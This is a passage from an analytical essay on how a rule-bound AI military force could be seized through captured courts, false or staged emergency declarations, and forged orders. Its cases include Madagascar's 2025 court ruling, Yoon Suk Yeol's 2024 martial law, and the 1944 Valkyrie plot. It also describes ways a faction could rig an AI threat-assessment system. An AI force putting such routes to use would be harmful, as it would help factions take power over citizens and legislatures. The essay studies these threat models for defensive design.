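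Immediately afterwards, CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the unit had taken power and was suspending several institutions, including the High Constitutional Court, according to *Madagascar* (2025), a bulletin from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy. Later that day the suspended court declared the presidency vacant and invited Randrianirina to exercise the functions of head of state. Reuters' *Madagascar's top court invites army colonel to serve as president* (2025) reports that the court published the decision on its website, together with a request for elections within 60 days.

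The court had to rule out the president and those next in line before it could turn to the colonel. allAfrica's *12 octobre 2025-2026* (2026), an anniversary article reprinted from the newspaper Midi Madagasikara, quotes the main steps. The judges found that Rajoelina could not carry out the president's duties from abroad and called this a "passive abandonment" of power, which left the office vacant. The president of the Senate was next in line, but that post was also vacant because its holder had lost it two days earlier. The government could have taken over collectively, but it was unable to function in the circumstances. That left "the competent military authority", which the court identified as Randrianirina.

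Rajoelina's office called the Assembly's vote void because he had dissolved the Assembly. APAnews' *Madagascar presidency condemns attempted coup* quotes the office's statement that "no authority can be acquired through force or outside constitutional procedures". When the court's decision came out, the office immediately rejected that too and insisted that Rajoelina was still president, VOV World reported.

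Within a few days, a rule-bound force in Antananarivo, the capital, would have received a presidential decree, a parliamentary vote, a proclamation by Colonel Randrianirina and a court ruling, all contradicting one another. The ruling, numbered 10-HCC/D3, was genuine. It came from the constitutional court and was on the official website. If the force had been instructed to follow the highest court, it would have been taking orders from Randrianirina by that evening.

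A more careful check might have rejected the ruling. The constitution lists who may bring a case to the court: the head of an institution, a quarter of the members of either chamber, and certain other public bodies. The petitioner, Siteny Randrianasoloniaiko, was only a vice president of the Assembly. Ramasy (2025), in *Rebuilding and constitutional transition in Madagascar*, points out that the judges avoided this problem by not deciding whether the petition was admissible. They relied instead on a "power to regulate state institutions", which is not in the constitution or any statute and was based only on the court's own 2018 decision during another political crisis.

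The kind of law-reading AI system that O'Keefe and colleagues hope for could have found both defects within seconds. It would also have found the 2018 precedent, and a constitutional court's own case law normally carries great weight. To refuse the ruling, the system would have had to decide that the highest court was wrong about the limits of its own powers, and few people would want an army of soldiers or machines to make that decision.

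The defect in standing would also have been easy to fix. Well over a quarter of the deputies had just voted to remove the president, so the colonel's supporters could probably have collected enough signatures for a proper petition. They would have done so if they had known that the machines would check for one. The missing power was a more serious defect because signatures could not supply it.

If the colonel's suspension of the court was valid, the court had no authority to rule that evening; otherwise, its ruling benefited the man who had just announced its closure, at the head of troops who had taken power. A machine that only looked up the ruling would miss both problems. The judges may not have acted out of fear. Rajoelina had in fact left, crowds celebrated the change, and deputies from his own party had voted for his removal. Ramasy calls the takeover akin to a "good" coup because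 it had the support of both the population and the constitutional authority, but still concludes that the court legalized a coup. Reasonable people could have welcomed the outcome and still not wanted an army to obey the ruling automatically.

### What the ruling was worth afterwards

Randrianirina rejects the word "coup" and says that the court "transferred power" to him, according to the German broadcaster DW. His government's decrees also rely on the court's decision. The Presidency of Madagascar's *Décret n° 2025-1101* (2025), which appointed a prime minister, cites the constitution and then the decision as its legal basis. The Government of Madagascar's *Décret n° 2026-973* (2026), which appointed the head of the prime minister's military office, still lists the decision among its grounds. A single ruling thus supports later appointments, including military ones, much as the first document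 did in the imagined coup that opened this discussion. A force that traced a minister's authority back through these decrees would find every step in order until it reached the ruling of October 14.

The limits the court attached have had less effect. The sixty-day deadline passed without an election. The judges had also written that the constitution is not meant to leave a president's powers for long with people who would not ordinarily hold them, and the anniversary article raises the question of whether twelve months counts as long. *Madagascar Court Allows Constitution Vote* (Diarra, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court ruled that a constitutional referendum could take place before the presidential vote due in 2027. Here a rule-bound force might have an advantage over human soldiers. If its designers made it treat a time limit as part of the ruling, the colonel's authority would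 have lapsed on the sixty-first day unless the court renewed it. Because renewal would have depended on the judges, a ruler would have a strong reason to care who they are.

### Replacing the judges

Packing a court with allies takes longer than threatening its judges, but it gives a faction the rulings it wants whenever it wants them. Threats must be repeated each time the judges might disobey, and they leave angry witnesses. In *Abusive Judicial Review* (2020), Landau and Dixon use the title term for decisions in which judges intentionally attack the core of electoral democracy, and they argue that such decisions are not uncommon. Courts around the world have legitimated antidemocratic laws, banned opposition parties, abolished presidential term limits and repressed opposition-controlled legislatures, including Venezuela's congress, one of the paper's two main examples. Would-be authoritarians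 sometimes capture a court first and then use it this way.

Some of the rulings on that list only approve what a government has already done. In others the court does the damage itself, for instance by disabling a legislature. The second kind is more dangerous with an AI force, because under the ruling the machines no longer have to recognize the authority of a body that could have objected.

An AI system could not reliably identify a packed court by reading its reasoning. Balkinization's *Domesticating Constitutionalism* (2021), a review of a book by Dixon and Landau, describes how populist leaders argue in the name of democracy that constitutional limits may not restrain the will of the people. Captive courts in Bolivia and Nicaragua used similar reasoning to strike down term limits. An AI system checking such a judgment for authoritarian language would instead find a defense of voters'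 rights.

On December 22, 2025, a presidential decree announced that three judges on Madagascar's court, all appointed by Rajoelina, had decided to resign. Their successors took the oath the next day. According to International IDEA's bulletin for that month, the three judges denied having written or submitted any resignation and said armed soldiers had escorted them from their homes to the swearing-in.

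In 2026, prosecutors obtained permission to prosecute four of the court's judges for "conspiracy to destabilise the state", Muchira Gachenge reports in the Nairobi Law Monthly. The judges had allegedly committed this offense by ruling that a petition for Randrianirina's removal was admissible. The justice minister accused them of breaking the procedural rules on who may bring a case to the court. Gachenge observes that the process that brought Randrianirina to power followed those rules no better.

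Two later decisions suited the government. AFP's *Madagascar top court rejects bid to remove president* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court dismissed as inadmissible a lawmaker's petition to remove Randrianirina. On December 2 it dismissed a petition from Randrianasoloniaiko, whose request had led to the 2025 ruling. He and three colleagues wanted the court to annul the Assembly's November 24 vote to remove them from its governing board. The court held that the four had no standing, citing the article of the constitution that it had bypassed fourteen months earlier, and rejected the request to use its power of regulation. Midi Madagasikara's *Siteny Randrianasoloniaiko* (2026) calls this a reversal of the court's case law, made under the same presiding judge but after four other members had been replaced.

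These decisions don't prove that the new judges took orders. The December ruling looks closer to the text of the constitution than the 2025 ruling, and a court may correct itself. But the decisions create a problem for a machine that defers to the court, because the judges have now refused to use the power that made Randrianirina head of state, while the older ruling still stands.

A register check would have revealed very little of this. The force would have found a valid decree on the resignations, three properly taken oaths, and rulings signed by judges on the current list. The evidence of packing lay in the former judges' denials, which had no official form. A designer could tell the force to count only judges who held their seats on some earlier date. This is the lesson of the Beanstalk attack, where the software counted votes at the moment of decision. The rule would stop a sudden packing,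 but it would also disqualify judges who had properly replaced colleagues who died or retired, and a patient faction could pack the court and wait until its judges qualified.

### From approving a coup to starting one

Courts have often approved takeovers after the fact. Ramasy lists 1972, 1975, 2002 and 2009 as earlier occasions on which Madagascar's authorities gave changes of power a legal form. The 2009 change benefited Rajoelina, whom the court declared absent in 2025. CAPSAT mutinied on March 8, 2009, and carried out a coup on March 17. The sitting president resigned, and the next day the court accepted the military's choice of Rajoelina, who was 34, although the constitution set a minimum age of 40. JURIST's *Madagascar court approves president installed by military* (2009) reports that the judges allowed him at most two years. The transition he led lasted until 2013.

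Because of repeated coups in French-speaking Africa, constitutional courts there keep having to apply constitutions whose operation soldiers have just interrupted. *L'office du juge constitutionnel en circonstances exceptionnelles* (Hamadou, 2023) examines the role of constitutional judges after the coups in Burkina Faso and Mali.

This kind of approval helps new rulers. Ramasy thinks that Randrianirina won some international acceptance mainly because parliament and the court kept working, contrary to what he had announced on the first day. But in 2009 the soldiers had already chosen a side by the time the judges ruled, so a refusal would have embarrassed Rajoelina without moving any units out of the capital.

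Under a fixed rule of deference, the machines stay where they are until the court rules, then obey whoever the ruling names. A court ruling would then start a coup instead of certifying it at the end. The rule also greatly increases what a small force can accomplish. CAPSAT was a single unit, and other armed services were making their own choices. According to the petition to the court, the gendarmerie and prison staff had declared that they would take orders only from their own chiefs. A plotter with one loyal unit has to worry about all the others. If most of the army consisted of machines that deferred to the court, the plotter would need only enough soldiers to surround the judges, and the machines would obey the resulting ruling.

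Requiring the ruling first also makes a coup harder in one respect. Judges who approve a finished coup run little risk and are accepting something they can't undo, but judges who rule for the plotters beforehand are joining a conspiracy that might fail and send them to prison. Some who would go along with a coup afterwards would refuse to help start one.

Requiring a judge's approval is a weaker protection than it looks. With human troops, a judge who signs still can't be sure that the soldiers will follow. With an AI force that always defers to the court, the signature itself makes the takeover likely to succeed, so a frightened or ambitious judge has less reason to fear ending up on the losing side. A judge who refuses is the only obstacle to the faction's control of the army, and can expect to be threatened or removed. The faction can avoid this difficulty by packing the court with its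 supporters in advance.

### When courts stop a seizure of power

The record does not support having an AI force ignore courts, and one of the best counterexamples comes from the same court in Madagascar. In 2015 the parliament impeached President Hery Rajaonarimampianina, who complained of irregularities in the vote. The court threw out the impeachment as "unfounded", and the president stayed in office, which helped avoid a political crisis, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Madagascar court throws out impeachment of president*. A force that obeyed the parliament and ignored judges would have abandoned the president after that vote.

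In Senegal in 2024, challengers asked the Constitutional Council to overturn official acts that stood in the way of holding the presidential election on schedule. The council broadly sided with them on February 15. Soma (2024), in *Insurrection juridictionnelle au Senegal* ("Judicial insurrection in Senegal"), asks whether the decision amounts to a revolution in the council's case law. An AI force designed to distrust any ruling that departs sharply from precedent might therefore have rejected this one, even though it protected an election. The same test might have caught Madagascar's 2025 ruling, although the judges there did have one precedent to cite.

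Courts also depend on outside support. A University of Wisconsin Law School summary credits collective action by Pakistan's lawyers in 2007 with helping to restore a chief justice whom the executive had removed. Such a campaign takes time, and it works partly because officials and soldiers can see that much of the profession rejects the removal. If an AI force accepted whichever judge the register lists, the lawyers would have nobody to persuade except the people who control the register.

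In 2015 the judges left the existing commander-in-chief in place, so the forces had to do nothing new, but in 2025 the judges gave them a new commander. A rule could treat these cases differently, letting a court's ruling stop the force from acting but requiring something more before a ruling could transfer command. The court could then still block the force but could not activate it by itself, so a faction would gain much less by capturing the court.

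But the distinction favors whoever already holds office. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, a democracy needs a court ruling that transfers command. A force that requires further approval before acting on such a ruling would keep obeying the president until that approval came, and the president could concentrate on preventing it. The designers would have to weigh the risk that a faction captures the court to take power against the risk that a faction already in power ignores the court to stay.

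## Emergency declarations on false or staged grounds

A president who already holds office may not need the court. Most constitutions let somebody declare an emergency and use the army more freely while it lasts, and often one signature is enough. An AI force could hardly ignore such declarations, since armies exist partly for emergencies. A sitting leader could therefore declare an emergency that does not exist, or secretly cause the attack or riot that the declaration cites. A faction without the presidency can first install someone who has the power to sign, as Myanmar's army did in 2021.

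### The parts of an emergency power

An emergency power has five parts: a factual ground, such as an invasion; a person who certifies that the ground exists; a procedure, such as consulting the cabinet; the powers the declaration releases; and someone who can end the emergency. Software can check most of these against records, but deciding whether the emergency is real takes judgment. For example, software can verify the president's signature, look for cabinet minutes and a notice to the legislature, compare an order with the list of released powers, and count the votes to end the emergency.

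South Korea's constitution covers all five parts, and President Yoon Suk Yeol tested them when he declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024. The table compares the rules in the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* with what happened. The account of events mostly follows the Constitutional Court's findings in the ruling that removed Yoon from office, which *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* gives in English.

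| Part | What the constitution requires | What happened | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual ground | War, armed conflict or a similar national emergency that calls for troops | Yoon cited impeachments of officials, budget cuts and suspicions of election fraud | No |
| Certifier | The president | Yoon made the declaration himself, on television | Yes |
| Procedure | Cabinet deliberation, countersignatures by the prime minister and the ministers concerned, prompt notice to the National Assembly | A short briefing for some ministers, no countersignatures, no prompt notice | Mostly |
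| Powers released | Special measures on warrants, speech, the press, assembly and association, and on the powers of the executive and the judiciary | A decree banned the Assembly's activities, and soldiers entered its main building | Yes |
| Who can end it | A majority of all the Assembly's members, whose request the president must obey | The Assembly voted, and the cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after it began | Yes |

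The list of powers released under martial law includes none over the legislature. Martial law can change how the executive and the courts work, but the Assembly keeps its powers, including the power to vote to end martial law. An AI force that compared its orders with that list should have refused to enter the Assembly building, even if the declaration was genuine.

### Yoon's reasons and the missing procedure

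The opposition controlled the Assembly. In a late-night address, Yoon accused liberal lawmakers of being "anti-state" forces who sympathized with North Korea, and complained mainly about their impeachments of senior officials and cuts to his budget (ABC News, *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, 2026).

The Constitutional Court measured each of Yoon's complaints against the constitutional test. Members of the Assembly had proposed 22 impeachment motions since he took office, and the judges agreed that this raised concerns about political pressure, but only two impeachment trials were under way that night. The laws he objected to had not taken effect, because he had sent them back or withheld them. The government was still running on the 2024 budget, and the full Assembly had not yet voted on the next one. Suspicions of election fraud alone did not amount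 to an immediate crisis. Yoon also had ordinary remedies for these complaints, such as asking the Assembly to reconsider a bill. The court removed him by eight votes to none, and I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* notes that the judges wrote separately only on procedural points.

It was a relatively easy case, because a budget dispute is plainly not a war. A current AI model would probably have recognized this if its designers had let it assess whether the emergency was real. A force that checked only for a presidential declaration would not have made that assessment.

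A cabinet meeting can take place without any deliberation, so the procedure is harder to check than it looks. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before he went on television, and several testified that he just told them his decision, according to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The Constitutional Court held that this was not deliberation, because he gave the ministers no details and no chance to state an opinion. The Seoul High Court also found that he had violated the rights of nine other cabinet members by inviting them too late or not at all.

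Yoon was tried for perjury over his testimony that he had always intended to convene the cabinet. Prosecutors argued that he summoned extra ministers only after the prime minister advised it. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in November 2026. A machine checking whether a cabinet meeting had taken place would have had to settle within minutes a question that was argued in court for a year.

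Yoon also falsified the official proclamation to hide the procedural lapse, and later destroyed the document. In July 2026 the Supreme Court finalized a seven-year sentence for this, for bypassing the cabinet and for using his security service to resist arrest. The falsified document shows why it matters when a rule-bound force checks its orders. A force that accepted paperwork after the fact might have found everything in order, while one that required the countersignatures before moving would have had no valid order to obey that night.

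On this evidence, a strict fixed rule would have worked fairly well in Seoul, where human soldiers did enter the Assembly. But Yoon did not have to satisfy such a rule and had little reason to prepare for one. A president who knew that the machines would check for countersignatures could spend months replacing reluctant ministers, though he would then have to let more people into the plan, and any of them might reveal it.

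### Blocking the end of an emergency

A faction that declares a false emergency also has to keep others from ending it. South Korea's rule for ending martial law requires a majority of all National Assembly members, so each member whom the police keep outside has the same effect as a vote against ending it.

Yoon tried to block the vote. The Constitutional Court found that he told the army's special warfare commander that the Assembly seemed to lack a quorum, and that the troops should break down the doors and drag out the people inside. After six calls from Yoon, the national police chief ordered a complete blockade, and some members had to climb over a wall to get in. They still voted within about three hours of the declaration. The court attributed this to citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties.

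An AI force that obeyed Yoon's declaration could have kept members out of the legislature, prolonging the emergency that put the force under his orders. The legislature's power to end an emergency therefore offers little protection if the declaration also lets the force act against the legislature.

South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law when the National Assembly requests it, but the Assembly's vote does not itself end martial law. Ending it, like declaring it, has to go through the cabinet. President Yoon took about three hours to lift martial law after the vote. A force whose rule was "obey until the president ends martial law" would have stayed under his emergency orders for those three hours, and for longer if he had ignored the vote.

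### Yoon's defense and the insurrection trial

In his closing statement on appeal, Yoon said he declared martial law to alert citizens to a paralyzed government, according to 홍 and 이 (2026) in *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고*, a Korean report. He said he expected from the outset that the Assembly would demand an end to it, and that he intended each side to use its constitutional powers openly. He denied ordering a blockade or any arrests. He also argued that the emergency ended within hours, without casualties, because the president accepted the Assembly's vote, so it cannot have been an insurrection. His lawyers pointed out that courts had acquitted two officers who went to the Assembly and the election commission that night.

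The Constitutional Court had already rejected the argument that martial law was a warning, because the law does not allow a president to declare it for that purpose and because Yoon had used troops and police against the Assembly. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026), the court ruled that sending troops to the Assembly was an attempt to paralyze parliament and arrest key politicians. The special counsel, an independent prosecutor, has asked the appeals court for the death penalty, which is the only sentence besides life imprisonment that the law allows for the leader of an insurrection, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). The appeals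 court will rule on January 26, 2027.

Yoon's account that he declared martial law as a gesture is troubling for a rule-bound force even if it is true. The gesture works only if everyone who receives the orders understands it as one, and machines that obey declarations would enforce martial law.

### The drones over Pyongyang

Yoon would have had much stronger factual grounds for declaring martial law if North and South Korea had been fighting in December 2024. Two courts have now found that he tried to create such grounds. North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times in October 2024 to drop propaganda leaflets. South Korea's defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, issued a vague denial, and the ministry then refused to confirm or deny the flights. Tensions rose sharply, but no clash followed.

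On June 12, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced both men to 30 years. It found that Yoon had ordered the flights to raise tensions and create a basis for martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026) reports. The judges said the operation had a private purpose unrelated to national security or defense, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA's *尹錫悅為戒嚴派無人機遭判30年* (2026).

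On December 4 the Seoul High Court cut both sentences to 23 years. The appeals judges held that the crime charged, benefiting the enemy, requires actual damage to the country's military interests. They still found that Yoon approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, and called the plan to provoke North Korea "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The special counsel's team had argued that a drone crash caused such damage by exposing classified information, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

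Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of trash-carrying balloons North Korea had sent south earlier that year. After the first verdict, they argued that convicting him would harm the country's security. The balloons were real, and a state may have good reasons to keep such a response secret.

An outside observer would have struggled to tell a reprisal from a provocation. If North Korea had fired back, the armed conflict would have been real, and radar, intelligence reports and journalists would all have confirmed it. An AI force with excellent judgment about whether a conflict existed would have correctly concluded that one did. To refuse Yoon's orders, it would also have had to know who provoked the conflict and why. Prosecutors indicted Yoon over the flights more than a year later, and the first conviction took another seven months.

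Staging the provocation also required a unit that would obey. The former head of South Korea's Drone Operations Command was a defendant in the same case, and everyone in a chain of command like that is a potential witness. If machines had planned and flown the missions, fewer people would have known about them. The machines' logs might have survived as evidence, but only if the plotters did not control the logs.

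Yoon declared the emergency even without the clash. The poor pretext did not stop him because he could certify the emergency himself.

### Enrile's car, 1972

People still dispute whether an attack that preceded martial law in the Philippines was staged. On the evening of September 22, 1972, gunfire in metropolitan Manila hit a car in the convoy of Defense Secretary Juan Ponce Enrile, who was unhurt. President Ferdinand Marcos announced martial law the next day, citing the attack as one of his reasons, and stayed in power until 1986.

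Enrile said in February 1986, when he broke with Marcos and joined the revolt that ousted him, that the ambush had been faked to help justify martial law. In a memoir published in 2012, he maintained that it was genuine. He had a motive for each account, since the 1986 confession discredited Marcos and by 2012 he had a long career to defend. Marcos's proclamation of martial law is dated September 21, the day before the attack, which suggests that he had already decided to impose it whether or not the ambush was real.

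Software comparing the two dates could have detected this, but it could not have determined whether the ambush was staged, because a damaged car, a police report and a minister's statement look much the same either way.

The 1987 Philippine constitution gives part of that judgment to people other than the president. The president can declare martial law only in case of invasion or rebellion, when public safety requires it, and for no more than 60 days unless Congress extends it. Any citizen can ask the Supreme Court to review whether the facts justify the declaration, and the court must decide within 30 days. An AI force that obeyed the declaration in the meantime could still do a great deal.

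### When only the leader may judge

Rules for AI forces could let the leader alone decide whether an emergency is real. American law came close to this in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had refused to report for duty in the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, and he challenged the president's authority to call him up. Justice Joseph Story, writing for the US Supreme Court, answered that a 1795 statute let the president alone decide whether the danger existed, and that the decision bound everyone else. Story reasoned that a militia would be useless against a sudden invasion if every officer and soldier could weigh the evidence before obeying. He admitted that a president might abuse the power, but he relied on elections, the watchfulness of Congress and the character of presidents to prevent it.

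Story's rule could be written almost unchanged into the specification of a rule-bound force. The president certifies the emergency, and the soldier checks only that he has. But the remedies Story relied on take time, and a president whose troops never hesitate might use those troops against Congress or an election before the remedies can work. Story was also ruling on a soldier who had refused an order. Whether a court must defer to the president as completely as a soldier does is a separate question, and it came up again in 2025.

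The Insurrection Act, which descends from early militia laws, lets the president send troops into a state at the request of its government, or without a request when the president considers that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must issue a proclamation ordering the people involved to disperse, and software could easily check whether one had been issued. But the statute does not require a vote in Congress or set a time limit.

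The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets detailed procedures for declaring an emergency but does not define one. A president has to name the statutory powers in use, send the declaration to Congress, publish it, and renew it every year. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it, as President Trump did twice in 2019 when Congress voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border. Ending an emergency without the president's agreement therefore takes two-thirds of each house, whereas a simple majority was enough in Seoul. A faction that holds the presidency needs just over a third of one chamber to stop Congress from ending its emergency.

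### The National Guard cases

In 2025 Trump sent National Guard troops, whom state governors normally command, into several cities over the governors' objections. He relied on 10 U.S.C. § 12406, which lets the president take over a state's Guard in case of invasion or rebellion, or when the "regular forces" are not enough to enforce federal law. California, Oregon and Illinois sued.

The Illinois case reached the Supreme Court. The government alleged that frequent and sometimes violent protests at an immigration processing facility in Broadview, near Chicago, had damaged federal property, threatened officers and greatly impeded immigration enforcement (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). On October 4 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, and members of the Texas Guard followed the next day. The administration relied on *Martin v. Mott* to argue that courts owed the president's assessment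 great deference. It interpreted the "regular forces" that could not cope as civilian officers, such as those of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

Illinois answered that "regular forces" must mean the US military, as Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Trump v. Illinois* explains. On that reading, the president would have to show that the military could not do the job. The challengers also disputed the facts. ACLU of Illinois (2025) called the grounds a "manufactured rationale". GBH (2025) reported that two lower courts rejected the claim that the protests amounted to a rebellion or the danger of one.

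Judges disagreed about how closely to look at the facts. In the California case, a federal appeals court held in June 2025 that judges may review the president's decision but must defer to it heavily, and it let that deployment continue. In October, Oregon trial judge Karin Immergut acknowledged the same duty to defer but blocked the deployment to Portland because she found the president's account of the city "simply untethered to the facts".

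On December 23 the Supreme Court refused, 6–3, to let the Illinois deployment go ahead while the case continued. The unsigned opinion held that "regular forces" probably means the military (Bloomberg Government, *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment*, 2025). The statute therefore probably does not permit a Guard deployment where the president could not legally send active-duty troops (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, 2025). The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the military from enforcing the law at home, and Trump had not invoked a statute that makes an exception, according to a passage quoted in Richardson's *Supreme Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois* (2025). Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dissented. Even Alito wrote that the country has traditionally been wary of using soldiers as police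 (Law Dork, *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort*).

The majority considered whether the statute the president cited gave him the authority he claimed, so it did not have to decide how dangerous Broadview was. Software that reads law could make the same check. An AI force with that check might have refused to go to Chicago on that ground, without judging the protests.

This check works only until the president cites a stronger legal basis. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result because the president had not found that the regular forces were unable to execute the law, and a president can make that finding. Legal scholars cited by Just Security say Trump could also claim inherent constitutional authority to use active-duty troops or invoke the Insurrection Act, although the court's reasoning creates new obstacles to both. After the ruling he announced a withdrawal from Chicago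 but promised to "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form". In January 2026 Illinois cited the decision in asking the appeals court to affirm the original order (*Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal*, 2026).

For weeks during the litigation, the appeals court let the president keep the Guard under federal control but blocked him from deploying it in Illinois. Such a split may be harder to arrange with an AI force, because whoever commands it might also be able to change its software.

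An AI force's legal limits also depend on who interprets the statute for it. *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, explains that the president's interpretation of the law is binding within the executive branch. Earlier presidents mostly left interpretation to lawyers who had some independence from the president's wishes. In February 2025, an executive order made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general controlling for all executive branch employees, and Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. If an AI force were bound by the same opinions, the president could satisfy a condition such as "the statute allows it" by saying that it does, until a court ruled otherwise.

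### Emergencies that never end

AI could also create the emergencies that presidents use to justify extra powers. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, law professor Rozenshtein (2025) notes that American courts usually defer when a president invokes an emergency. In his view, this power was limited because real emergencies were rare and temporary. AI weakens that limit by helping foreign attackers find weaknesses and automate attacks faster than defenders can respond, so the threat stays high and continues to justify emergency powers.

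Rozenshtein's example is an AI-assisted attack on power grids, banks or water plants. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency statutes and the powers of the commander in chief, and AI systems start monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis passes in two days, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, so it is ready for the next emergency. Rozenshtein thinks the constitutional system permits this because presidents act before Congress can react, secrecy hides the details, and judges defer. He adds that the AI race with China could itself become a permanent emergency.

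Part of this has happened without AI. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies now in force, which suggests that weak rules for ending emergencies matter at least as much as new threats. His claim about deference looks a little less secure since *Trump v. Illinois*, which came two months after his October 2025 lecture. But that case concerned a statute about troops at home and protests that reporters and local officials could observe. Judges would find it much harder to question a classified report of a foreign cyberattack, because the government would control the evidence.

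Rozenshtein briefly warns that the president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. Designers of a rule-bound force would be tempted to rely on these assessments, because the factual ground is the one part of an emergency power that software cannot otherwise look up. The force would then obey the declaration if the assessment system reported a threat above some level.

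Whoever runs the assessment system would then control the factual basis for a declaration as well as the power to sign it. A faction inside the executive could lower the threshold, choose which reports the system receives, or rewrite its instructions, all without any official having to lie. Even an untampered system would count a staged attack as grounds for an emergency, since the attack would be real. Congress could run a second system as a check, but the executive controls access to intelligence, so it would also decide what information the second system received.

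## Forged, impersonated and deepfaked orders

A faction that controls neither a court nor the presidency can still send an AI force an order and pretend it comes from someone entitled to give it. Impostors did this to human soldiers long before computers, and those cases show which checks exposed them.

### The Captain of Köpenick

On October 16, 1906, Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison, put on a Prussian Guards captain's uniform he had assembled from second-hand shops. He stopped four soldiers and a sergeant on their way back to barracks and sent the sergeant to report to his superiors. He collected six more men at a shooting range, took them all by train to Köpenick, a town east of Berlin, and occupied the town hall. He arrested the mayor and the treasurer for corruption, took about 4,000 marks from the treasury, and left a signed receipt. The soldiers escorted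 the prisoners to Berlin for interrogation while Voigt changed his clothes and disappeared. The police caught him ten days later, after a former cellmate informed on him.

The soldiers followed a simple rule to obey a captain, and they recognized a captain by his uniform. Voigt could satisfy that rule for the price of some used clothes. The mayor reportedly asked for a warrant, and Voigt pointed to the soldiers' bayonets. The mayor was right to ask for one, but the soldiers, who had the weapons, had not done so.

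Voigt also kept others from checking his story. He dismissed the sergeant, the soldier best placed to know the unit's real orders. At the town hall, he told the local police to block calls to Berlin from the post office for an hour, since a single call could have exposed him.

### An approved plan and a false message

The officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on July 20, 1944, used an emergency plan, code-named Valkyrie, that the army itself had approved, which was a much better credential than a uniform. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander 2019) traces how the plan changed. Staff officers drew it up in the winter of 1941–42 to mobilize reinforcements quickly. General Friedrich Olbricht, an opponent of the regime who ran the General Army Office in Berlin, extended it to cover unrest inside Germany, such as revolts by prisoners of war. Another conspirator, Henning von Tresckow, added rapid reaction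 units, and the army formally issued the revised plan on July 31, 1943. From then on, the commanders of Germany's military districts told Olbricht's staff every Friday how many Valkyrie troops were ready.

Soldiers all over the country had standing instructions to deploy when the code word arrived. The conspirators had to send it and give a reason. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin believing that Hitler was dead.

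The conspirators' telex to the military districts opens by announcing Hitler's death. In the English text in German History in Documents and Images' *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, an "unscrupulous clique of party leaders" has tried to seize power, so the government has declared martial law and given executive power and supreme command to the signatory, Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben. In fact, Hitler had survived, the conspirators had invented the clique, the government had declared nothing, and Witzleben was in the officers' reserve without a command. The claims of a vacancy, an emergency and a transfer of command all depended on the reader believing that Hitler was dead.

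The orders sent in the name of General Friedrich Fromm were harder to recognize as false. Fromm commanded the Reserve Army, and only he and Hitler could put Valkyrie into effect. He telephoned headquarters, learned that Hitler was alive and refused to take part. Stauffenberg, his chief of staff, and two other conspirators locked him up and issued the orders anyway. The orders came from the right building, over the right lines and in the right form. According to *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (Heinemann 2020), a study of how the coup ended, officers at Hitler's headquarters long believed that Fromm was behind them.

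### How the coup came apart

Major Otto Ernst Remer, a committed Nazi, commanded the guard battalion in Berlin. The alarm reached him shortly after 4 p.m., and soon after 5 his soldiers were moving out to seal off the government quarter. The city commandant, General Paul von Hase, was one of the conspirators and had expected Remer to obey as long as he believed the official account of the situation.

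Hans Wilhelm Hagen, a lieutenant who had come to lecture to the battalion that afternoon, became suspicious. He gives two reasons in his report, printed as Hagen (1955) in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*. According to the order, "the Wehrmacht" (the armed forces) had taken over the government, but no person was named, and Hagen also thought he had seen a retired field marshal driving through Berlin in full uniform. The first reason was a good one, but the second may have been mistaken identity. Hagen got Remer's permission to leave and rode by motorcycle to Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, while Remer kept carrying out the orders so that nobody would suspect the two men.

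This account, which Hagen gave the Nazi authorities, flatters Remer. A memo by Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann, printed with the report, is less favourable. According to evidence from one conspirator's trial, Remer was at first inclined to carry out everything he was told, and he went to see Goebbels only when Hase allowed it. Either way, the battalion moved before checking its orders.

Goebbels told Remer that Hitler was alive. Remer still had doubts, so at about 7 p.m. Goebbels put him on the telephone with Hitler. In Taylor's popular account, Hitler asked, "Do you recognize my voice?" Remer did. Hitler put him in command of all armed forces troops in Berlin, and Remer promised to put down the coup.

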